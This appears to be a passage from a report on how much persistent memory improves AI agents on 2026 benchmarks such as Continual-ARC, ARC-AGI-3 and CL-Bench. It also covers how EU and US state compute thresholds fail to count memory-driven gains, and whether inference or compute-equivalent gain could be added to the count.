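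A second experiment tested whether the content of the notes mattered. The agents started each forecasting problem with notes from earlier problems in the series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant notes improved the final result by similar amounts. This resembles the finding that meaningless symbols sometimes work as well as lessons. However, the comparison covers only one series, and Qin and colleagues ran each pair of conditions just once for most agents.

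AgentCL, another 2026 benchmark, also arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks into controlled series. Qin and colleagues cite it for the point that retaining experience does not necessarily help. Lenton and colleagues point out that its problems either appear once or return unchanged. It therefore distinguishes remembered answers from skills less cleanly than new grids do.

### From 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

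One result from August 2026 seems to contradict this pattern of modest gains. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO, running Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where the model alone had scored about 30%. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions. An agent has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with a first-time human player. AVO stores its earlier attempts, results and reasoning, and a supervisor program steps in when it gets stuck.

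AVO played the 25 public games, which have 183 levels, and needed 6,624 actions. The result doesn't cover the benchmark's semi-private and private games. The 30% came from a separate test by the benchmark's organisers, which used a different reasoning setting and harness. NVIDIA states that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution and that it did not isolate the effect of memory.

Opus 5's 30% may come from a harder set of games than the 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has an official score of 7.8% on the benchmark, but it scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. If Opus 5's score also covers the harder set, some of the rise to 100% reflects easier games.

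OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of memory on these games. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

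That is a large effect, but it comes from remembering the current game and requires no knowledge from earlier ones. The change also restored what the harness had been discarding, which the model had always had in training. If the organisers tested Opus 5 in a similar harness, its 30% score reflects the same handicap.

Opus 5 has since scored nearly as high with other harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95%. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026), an agent saved a complete log of each game and wrote scripts to analyse it, but could not see its files from any other game. Opus 5 scored between 96.87% and 99.95% in three runs. It can therefore finish almost all the games without memory of the others, so AVO's 100% is poor evidence that an agent gets better from one job to the next. AVO's result does show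 that testing a model with a bare harness can badly underestimate it.

### What memory can do in theory

The theoretical objection to memory is that it works like looking something up. In terms of the first section's formula, memory can change μ, the chance of retrieving each stored item c, but not how the frozen model responds to that item. If p(success | s, c) is the model's chance of solving task s after reading c, then

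Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(success | s, c) ≤ max_c p(success | s, c),

because an average can't exceed its largest term. Better notes can bring the model closer to the best it could do with any text in front of it. Only a change to the weights can raise that best.

Retrieval also scales badly if the store holds only past cases. Suppose the right decision depends on 20 yes-or-no features of a task. Those features have 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million. If similar-looking tasks can need opposite decisions, an agent may have to store cases for a large share of those combinations.

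A note can avoid this by stating a rule. The saved programs in Continual-ARC worked on grids that nobody had shown the agent, so they were more than a table of answers. The limit in the inequality is also generous, because the best possible text for a task might contain its full solution. In practice an agent falls short of that limit because nobody has written the useful note or because retrieval misses it. For the unseen rules in Continual-ARC, nobody had written the note.

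The inequality also applies to a single reading followed by a single answer. An agent that can save intermediate results and call the model again can do more, and complexity theory makes this precise. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers, so when it has to answer at once, it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

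Complexity theorists have proved that working out the final order of five cups after a list of shuffles is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, and that a transformer answering without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Most of them believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right order without intermediate steps for lists of every length.

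A harness makes the problem easy. The model reads one instruction, writes the new order of the cups to a file, and moves on to the next instruction. Each step is trivial, and the file saves the result for the next step. A frozen model with a harness can therefore compute things that the same model can't in a brief answer.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of improvement. The cups example shows that an agent can do longer calculations if it can save its place. A model that writes out its reasoning in one session has much the same advantage, and notes from last month's tasks don't add to that advantage. The proof also establishes only that a suitable harness exists, whereas the agents in Continual-ARC had adequate harnesses and still didn't save the right things.

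### Familiar or new tasks

Memory helps less the more a new task differs from the tasks used to build it. In Continual-ARC, good notes worked on new grids with old rules but failed on new rules. Ke and colleagues tested their agents on an intermediate case, office tasks that had played no part in building the memory but used the same tools and systems. Memory still added 8.4 points, probably because the agent had learned how the company's software behaves, which is useful for almost any job done with it.

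CL-Bench is a sharper test because several of its tasks change partway through. Asawa and colleagues compared the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent could rely only on what it had learned before, with the gain on later problems. GPT-5.4 with its full record gained virtually nothing on the first problem, and most of its benefit came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained more across the changes but adapted more slowly to new conditions.

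In Wu and colleagues' game-playing runs, each new level changed the layout and often the goal, and the agents abandoned 74% of their scripts when a level ended. Scripts called earlier scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from a previous level. Opus 5 usually wrote a new version of a script instead of calling the old one. In one game, it kept the five functions that described the rules and replaced the four that described the layout.

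The worst mistakes came from values, such as the board size, that were correct on one level and wrong on the next. The agent solved this by requiring itself to supply the value again each time. It never fixed its written notes this way, and only added new statements after the old ones.

### Weak or strong models

The weakest models gain little from memory, just as they gained little from borrowed skills. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in the same kind of loop in which Opus 5 scored 99.95%, and it scored between 6.78% and 8.39%. It also filled folders with scripts, but never reused one on a later level. In Continual-ARC, the smaller Qwen did not benefit from a stronger model's notes until it also had instructions for using them.

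A strong model may have little left to gain from memory. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results without memory, and their final solutions scored 0.9 and 0.8 points lower with it. The older Sonnet 4.6 scored about ten points lower than they did without memory and gained 7.6 points with it. If a model would find a good solution within half an hour anyway, memory can only help it find that solution sooner.

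This pattern depends on the task being within the models' reach. On harder material, the newest models seem to be the first that learn much at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests this in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, where models repeatedly play the complex card-based board game *Earthborne Rangers* and take notes. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it.

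In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scores far below expert players'. In October, Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card.

The July finding is now out of date. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Every playthrough is of the same game, so the improvement is unlikely to come from easier tasks. However, an agent that has learned to play one game well has learned a familiar task in the sense used above.

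The same change appears in CL-Bench's database questions. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6% on them. In Anthropic's later tests, newer models kept better notes, and Opus 5 gained about 59%, assuming a perfect score is 1. The two tests were set up differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the negative results from small or older models are a weak guide to how much memory helps the models of late 2026.

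### Short or long accumulation

The value of memory depends on how long an agent has for the current task and how long it has spent collecting experience. More time for the task makes memory less valuable. With memory, Qin and colleagues' five agents were on average 24.0 points ahead after a quarter of the half hour and 1.2 points ahead at the end. When Sol had an hour per problem instead of 15 minutes, memory had a smaller effect on its final solution but a larger effect on its first.

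More experience generally helps at first. On Qin and colleagues' artificial datasets, four of the five agents had a larger search advantage on every later problem than on the first, but each series had only five problems. CL-Bench's series run to tens of problems and Continual-ARC's to 200 grids. The longest comparison with a memoryless agent in the experiments described here is Hippo's, at 450 programming tasks. Hippo's two rivals declined over that run, so a gain over the first fifty tasks may not continue over the next four hundred.

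Longer runs on a single problem have produced steadier progress. AVO spent seven days improving code for a central calculation in language models on NVIDIA's chips. It tried more than 500 approaches and saved 40 versions, the best of which ran up to 10.5% faster than a leading published version. AVO then adapted the result to a related calculation in about 30 minutes. This suggests the saved work helped with the second task, though NVIDIA did not time an agent that started from scratch.

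ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* follows agents through very long interactions with an environment. Average performance closely fits a log-sigmoid curve: plotted against the logarithm of time, it rises slowly, then faster, and then levels off. On such a curve, going from ten hours to a hundred can matter as much as going from one hour to ten, but eventually another tenfold increase adds little. ByteDance Seed also estimates that learning speed doubles about every three months across model generations. If that continues, agents six months from now would learn in about one week what today's agents learn in four, without needing a longer record to learn from.

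## What the compute thresholds in law count

An agent that learns this quickly could be far more useful a month after its release than on the day its developer tested it. Yet whether the strictest rules apply to that developer depends mainly on how many operations went into training the model. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois all set thresholds for this number. Each law defines training a little differently, which matters for an agent that improves by writing files.

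### The European presumption

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models available at a given time. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the compute threshold, the law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The page uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and flags passages changed by the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, but flags none in Article 51.

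A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. A model below 10²⁵ can also belong to the category. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, lists "scaffolding" as one way a model below the threshold might pose a systemic risk. Scaffolding is another word for the harness, so the Commission was aware of the problem early on.

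In practice, though, a provider's duty to notify the Commission depends on compute alone, because the Commission hasn't adopted the further benchmarks that Article 51 allows for, at least in the July 2026 text. If an agent running on a model below the threshold became very capable through its notes, this duty wouldn't require the provider to report it, and the Commission would have to find out some other way.

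### Which operations count as training

Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the cumulative figure includes computation used to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data that a model writes). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give more detail. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

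Under the general rule in the guidelines, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and in particular anything that directly contributes to changing the weights. Although the wording is broad, it doesn't cover an agent's note-taking, because the rule interprets a phrase about computation used for training, and writing a note doesn't train the model. The note doesn't improve the model's own capabilities either, since without the folder of notes the model behaves exactly as it did before.

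The words "prior to deployment" are a weaker reason for leaving memory out, because the Commission also wants providers to keep tracking compute after release. It treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as development of the same model. Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, releases it, and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the total will pass 10²⁵. If the provider had got the same improvement from a folder of notes, the total would still be 9 × 10²⁴.

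However, the compute used to run a model can count if the output becomes training data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts unless the data is publicly accessible. Hippo, the memory system described earlier, attempts each task eight times and then writes a lesson. If a developer fine-tuned the model on the best of those eight attempts, the compute for all eight would count. When Hippo saves the lesson to a file instead, none of that compute counts.

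A developer might also let its agent collect notes for a year and then train its next model on them. The forward passes that produced the notes would then have generated synthetic data for the new model, and their compute would arguably count toward that model's compute total.

The guidelines count inference that feeds back into the weights, so two academic accounts need a small correction. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists inference compute as something the AI Act doesn't consider, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the Act as silent on inference. Both are right about the ordinary running of a model, which is what matters for memory.

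The Commission also lists compute that providers can leave out:

- running evaluations or safety tests that don't improve the model
- research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as a failed experiment that leads to a better training method
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate
- training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training

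Some memory systems come close to the last item. Memento trains a small network to choose past cases, and EpiCon trains two small models to manage a shared bank of lessons, but neither changes the model that answers the questions. Nothing on the list matches a lesson that an agent writes for itself, though the Commission notes that the list may change as technology evolves.

The hardest case is a library built before launch. A developer might have its model practise on websites for three months, save every procedure that works, and release the model and library together. There is a real argument for counting that computation, because it all took place before deployment and was meant to make the product more capable, and the recital's list of activities only gives examples. But Article 51 refers to computation used for the model's training, and all three of the recital's examples end in a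 change to the weights. Excluding the computation seems the more natural reading, though the guidelines don't address the question directly.

### When another company changes the model

Many agents run on a model that another company trained. Under the AI Act, a company can become a provider itself by heavily modifying a model, but the Act doesn't specify when this happens. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

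A good skill library might meet that test alone, since many users would call the gains on SkillsBench a significant change in capability. But the European Commission adds a numerical criterion, under which a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified only if the changes took more than a third as much training compute as the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

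Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so to use a third of the original compute, a company has to train on about a third as many tokens. The first section's example model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, so the limit would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, reached by fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens to make better use of a library would take 2.4 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of the limit. If the company only wrote the library, it would use no compute that counts toward the limit.

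A company often doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. If it can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally regards a language model as "general-purpose" once its training compute passes 10²³ operations.

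In the annex, the Commission defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes compute used to build a skill library. A broader cumulative measure applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model is one of them. It is uncertain whether that measure includes compute used to build libraries before launch.

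The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. The original provider can't escape its duties by describing an updated model as a new one. A company that passes the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model has systemic risk.

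One third is high even for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They proposed that the United States start counting fine-tuning at 15%. A lower percentage would cover more companies that retrain models, but it would still not cover a company that only adds memory, because its share is zero.

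### Three states with one definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

If memory counts anywhere in American law, it is under "other material modifications" in SB 53, which doesn't define the phrase. A large memory can materially change what an agent can do. The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" is also loose. It covers any "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent with a folder of notes would fit.

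The case against this reading is stronger. The phrase appears in a definition of how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It follows two methods that both change the weights, and courts commonly interpret a general term at the end of a list by the specific terms before it. The developer must also apply the modification to a "foundation model", which the bill defines partly by its training on a broad data set, and saving a file next to the model does not change the model.

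California's legislators had also seen broader wording in SB 1047, a stricter bill that they passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version of the bill that counted giving a model access to tools or data, and combining it with other software, as "post-training modification". According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the final version covered derivatives of large models, including a copy "combined with other software". That wording easily covers an agent with a memory tool. SB 53 has no similar wording, which suggests that "material modifications" means something narrower.

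SB 1047 would still have left a small model with an excellent library outside the law, because the bill covered a derivative only if the original model was already above the threshold.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally had different terms, but the governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same count. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

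| Law | Threshold | What the count includes | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Pre-training, fine-tuning, generating non-public training data | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "other material modifications" | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
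| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The state laws have no one-third rule. Coverage depends on whether a company is itself a "frontier developer", which California and New York define as a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it lightly hasn't used that much computing power.

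Illinois's definition is slightly less clear about whose computing power counts. An amendment in the Illinois General Assembly would have addressed this by releasing the original developer from responsibility for versions that unaffiliated companies create, and by making those companies responsible only if they met the definition themselves. The enacted definition doesn't include that passage. Illinois courts may eventually have to decide the point for fine-tuned models, but a company that only adds memory hasn't trained anything, so it should fall outside the definition either way.

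At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but Ansari lists it as revoked. A more recent order sets up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold. It leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

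By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition. The Legislature told it to consider whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour training compute. A developer can plan a training run but can't know in advance what its agent will write down over a year, and outsiders would find a private folder of those notes even harder to check than training compute.

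### The model and the system

Even a perfect count of training compute would describe only the model. Users interact with a system that combines the model with a harness, tools and often a memory. The model may belong to one company, the harness to another and the memory to a customer.

Suppose company A trains a model, company B uses it to build an agent for hospitals, and a hospital's staff use the agent for a year. By then the agent has saved hundreds of notes on how the hospital's records work and which mistakes to avoid. Company A has a training-compute figure for the model but may never see the notes. Company B may have duties under the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems, which depend mainly on what a system is for. The hospital owns the notes and has trained nothing. The agent is now better at its job than when company B delivered it, but no compute threshold applies to the model,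 agent and notes together.

Ansari argues that when a harness provides tools and persistent memory, "the capability resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". The experiments in earlier sections give this some support. He also concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is false for the most advanced systems. That is too strong if it means that compute is no longer informative, because on SkillsBench the stronger of two models gained more from the same skills, widening its lead. The legal difficulty remains even without the stronger conclusion, because a measure of the model misses any part of an agent's ability that is in its memory.

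The laws connect models and systems in some places. The European Commission confirms that when a provider builds its own model into its own product, the duties for the model continue alongside any duties for the system. The model duties can also apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, if the internal process is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

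In the three states, a developer's assessment of "catastrophic risk" covers how people use a model as well as how the developer trains it. The definitions exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software only if the model didn't materially contribute. An agent's attack would therefore usually still count, even if the agent had relied on a stored procedure. So the developer's duties cover risks from the whole system, but they apply only once its model is over the threshold.

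### A developer's own agent

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to particular companies. In the first case, a developer offers an agent that runs on the example model, which was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The agent saves notes for a year and becomes much better at its work, but the total is still 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. To come under the state laws, the developer would have to do at least another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of training.

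The developer takes on no new duty, but European law already requires it to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure. The Commission requires the risk assessment to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, including while people are using it. If a memory feature clearly changes what the agent can do, a developer would find it hard to justify leaving it out of the assessment.

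Suppose the same developer had trained its model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and had a large enough income for the full American rules to apply. California would require it to publish a safety framework, assess the risks of using the model inside the company, and send the state a summary of those assessments, by default every three months. An internal agent that has been learning for a year would be a natural subject for such an assessment.

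California also requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law leaves much of this decision to the developer, whose framework must describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to need a report. Growth in an agent's memory would never require a new report from a developer that looks only at changes to the weights, but it might from one that looks at performance. New York and Illinois have the same provision.

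### A customer's private skill library

In the second case, an accountancy firm pays to use the developer's agent and writes 500 private skills for its own staff. The firm isn't a provider in Europe or a frontier developer in the United States, because it hasn't trained a model. The developer's compute count doesn't change.

The developer still has its existing duties, and the reasoning behind the one-third rule suggests that they extend broadly to customers' libraries. The Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that sells an agent with a skills feature knows that customers will write skills and can consider what a skilled user might achieve with them, but it can't be expected to know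 what is in each customer's private folder.

If the accountancy firm also fine-tunes the model through the developer's online service, either the firm or the developer could be treated as having modified it, depending on the circumstances. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the fine-tuning could count as the developer's and its compute could be added to the developer's total, but the 500 skills would still add nothing.

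### A start-up with an open-weight model

The third company is a start-up that downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy. The original developer trained it with 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The start-up gives the model a library of skills written by a much stronger model and sells the resulting agent. All its customers' agents add new skills to the same library.

The model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the start-up has done no fine-tuning, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule, which would require 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations of fine-tuning. None of the state laws applies. The stronger model may have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but those operations do not count toward the smaller model's total. Even when a small model learns directly from a larger one, the Commission leaves out the compute that trained the larger one.

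If the start-up had instead chosen the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the original developer would have systemic-risk duties in Europe. Releasing the weights openly wouldn't exempt it, because the Act's lighter rules for open-source models don't extend to models with systemic risk. But the developer has no practical way to see what people do with downloaded copies, so its assessment could cover shared libraries only as a general possibility. The start-up would still have no duties as a provider of the model.

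There is one exception, which applies with or without the library. Some developers forbid the use of their models in the EU. If a developer has done so clearly and a start-up sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider. The start-up then has all of a provider's duties for that model, even if it trained none of the weights.

### Below and above the line

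The thresholds don't register memory in any of the three cases, but the consequences differ. Two agents could have identical folders of notes and nearly identical abilities, with one using a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the other a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. Neither number changes as the folders grow. The second developer already has to assess systemic risk continuously, so its assessments can reveal the growth. The first developer has no such duty, and its agent can improve for years without the developer acquiring one, unless somebody persuades the Commission to act on other grounds.

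For the developers of leading models, then, the compute count matters less than what their existing duties require. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that around 20 models already exceeded 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024. The American threshold of 10²⁶ covers fewer models. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful exceed it today, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More developers will come under these laws simply because they train larger models.

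The state laws also have a second threshold, based on revenue. Their main safety-framework duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. If better memory made an agent popular enough to push a frontier developer's combined revenue past that figure, the developer would acquire these duties without any further training. A company that has never trained a frontier model would not acquire them, whatever its revenue.

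The duty to report accidents also covers only frontier models. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California, and will have 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The California and Illinois legislatures encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models too, but don't require it. If the start-up's agent caused serious harm by following a skill from its shared library, none of the three laws would require the start-up to report it.

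## Whether a compute count could be extended to cover memory

Under the present definitions, an agent can improve for years without adding any operations to its model's training total. The most direct fix would be to add the operations the agent uses to build its memory, but this fails, and an easy estimate of those operations shows why.

### Counting the inference that builds a memory

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters on each token. At 2 FLOPs per parameter, it spends 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token. Its agent works through 10,000 tasks, processes a million tokens on each and saves what it learns:

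10⁴ tasks × 10⁶ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs = 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs

The compute for ten thousand tasks, more than twenty times Hippo's run of 450, is 0.002% of the American threshold of 10²⁶ and 0.02% of the European one. The agent would need 500 million tasks to reach 10²⁶ by itself.

The count is negligible for a single very experienced agent, but it can be enormous for a popular product whose agents retain nothing. A million agents that each process ten million tokens a day use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs a day in total. They reach 10²⁵ FLOPs in five days and 10²⁶ in fifty, whether or not they have any memory.

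These estimates are rough because they leave out two things. Relating each token to the others in the window takes extra computation, which raises the true figure for long documents. Caching lowers the figure by letting the software reuse its earlier processing of text that hasn't changed. But even if the estimate for the single agent were ten times too low, the total would be only 0.02% of 10²⁶.

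A regulator could count only the tokens that go into writing and revising the memory. That would exclude use that adds nothing to memory, but the counts would be even smaller. Anthropic's wiki took perhaps 64 million tokens by the earlier estimate, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on this model. Tokens spent on memory would also be hard to separate from tokens spent on the task, because when Hippo attempts a task eight times, the same attempts perform the task and supply the lessons for its memory.

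More fundamentally, the compute spent on a memory is a poor guide to its value. In Hippo's long comparison, the two rival systems kept adding entries and ended up performing worse than an agent with no memory. A person can write an excellent skill without any inference, and copying a finished library requires none either. A count of inference would therefore assign a high figure to an agent that learned slowly and zero to one that downloaded what the first had learned.

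### Ord's rule for inference

Pistillo and Villalobos do recommend counting inference, but they mean the extra computation a model spends on the problem in front of it, for example by reasoning for longer. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

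Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the same trade:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs gets 10,000 times the normal inference, that is four tenfold increases. The rule counts each one as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. This gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOPs. Ord warns against relying on the formula too much. Extra inference helps most where a person would need to reason methodically or where a program can check the answer, and many techniques stop helping beyond some point.

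The rule undercounts memory because a good note improves the answer without much extra inference. In Hippo, an agent with notes achieved in one attempt nearly what an agent without notes achieved in eight. Eight attempts take eight times the inference, which the rule converts into 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3 times the training compute. The notes raised the cost of a task by about 12%, which the rule converts into only 1.08 times the training compute if inference rose in proportion. In the killifish example, the agent reads thirty tokens instead of 41,000, so by the rule its memory makes it weaker.

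Ord also objects on legal grounds to including inference in a threshold. The present limits are meant to identify dangerous objects. If inference counted, the same weights could be under the limit for one customer and over it for another, depending on how each used them. With memory, whether the weights were over the limit could change from week to week even for the same customer.

He tentatively suggests keeping the 10²⁶ limit and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. A similar lower limit could apply to models trained to use memory, without anyone having to count notes. However, so many developers now train models to work with tools and files that the lower limit would probably apply to most new models above it, which would in effect lower the threshold for everyone.

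### Converting the gain into training compute

Another approach measures what the memory achieves, regardless of the resources it uses. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps.

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C.
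2. Add the improvement, such as a store of documents, and measure the new performance p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible for their compute. Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results. Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and several had a gain above 20. The technique closest to this subject is a version of RETRO that adds retrieval to a finished model through further training. With retrieval, a 172-million-parameter model predicted Wikipedia text better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so their compute differed by the same factor as their sizes, about 43. On a broad collection of web text, the gain was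 8 for one model size and 17 for another, and on two other test sets there was almost no gain.

These are historical figures for small models, and they measure how well a model predicts text, which is very different from how well it does a job. Fang and colleagues' later comparison of retrieval with extra training uses the same kind of measurement.

Published results rarely include a model that scores exactly p*, so the calculation often needs a curve. The usual assumption is that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Suppose it adds 5, and memory adds 8. The compute-equivalent gain is then

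10^(8/5) ≈ 40.

A regulator could multiply the training compute by this number. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, just under the European threshold, the outcome depends heavily on the slope of the curve:

| Points added by ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of 8 points from memory | Adjusted total for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 9 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 40 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 6 | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |

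The model passes both the American and European thresholds with the middle slope, but only the European one with the steepest. If more training hardly improves scores on a benchmark, the figure becomes absurdly large, even though memory added the same 8 points. Davidson and colleagues met this problem when their fitted curve gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques in mathematics, which they didn't believe.

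Small errors in the score matter too. If the true gain from memory lies between 5 and 11 points, the figure in the middle row could be anywhere from 10 to about 160. Many of the experiments described earlier had margins of error that wide.

The multiplier also depends on which tasks are tested. Suppose the agent's notes add 8 points on tasks like those it has practised and half a point on new ones. With the middle slope, the notes are equivalent to 40 times the training compute on familiar tasks and 1.3 times on new ones. The half point is invented, but the contrast is realistic. In Continual-ARC, notes written with expert guidance helped GLM far more on rules it had met than on new ones. More training usually improves a model across many subjects, and a single multiplier of 40 would wrongly imply that notes about one company's invoices do too.

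For some tasks, C′ doesn't exist, because no amount of training on public text would teach a model where a private company keeps its contracts. Davidson and colleagues warn that the measure is "not meaningful" when it compares a bare model with an agent that can run code, browse or store memories, because the bare model can't do the task at all. They suggest comparing two agents instead. A reset baseline does that, since both copies have the same tools and only one keeps its notes. But step 3 would still require a series of larger models in the same harness with their memory wiped, and if the model being tested is a leading one, larger models may not exist yet.

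A regulator who had made this conversion would already have the agent's scores with and without its memory. Those scores show what the agent can do more directly than an adjusted compute count would. The conversion is more useful as a rough guide to how far below a worrying level of training compute to set a threshold.

### Keeping the count as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a first filter, an easy way to find the models that need a closer look. Tests and risk assessments then determine what the developer has to do about those models. On this view, a threshold doesn't need to measure an agent's ability, as long as it rarely misses a model that needs a closer look.

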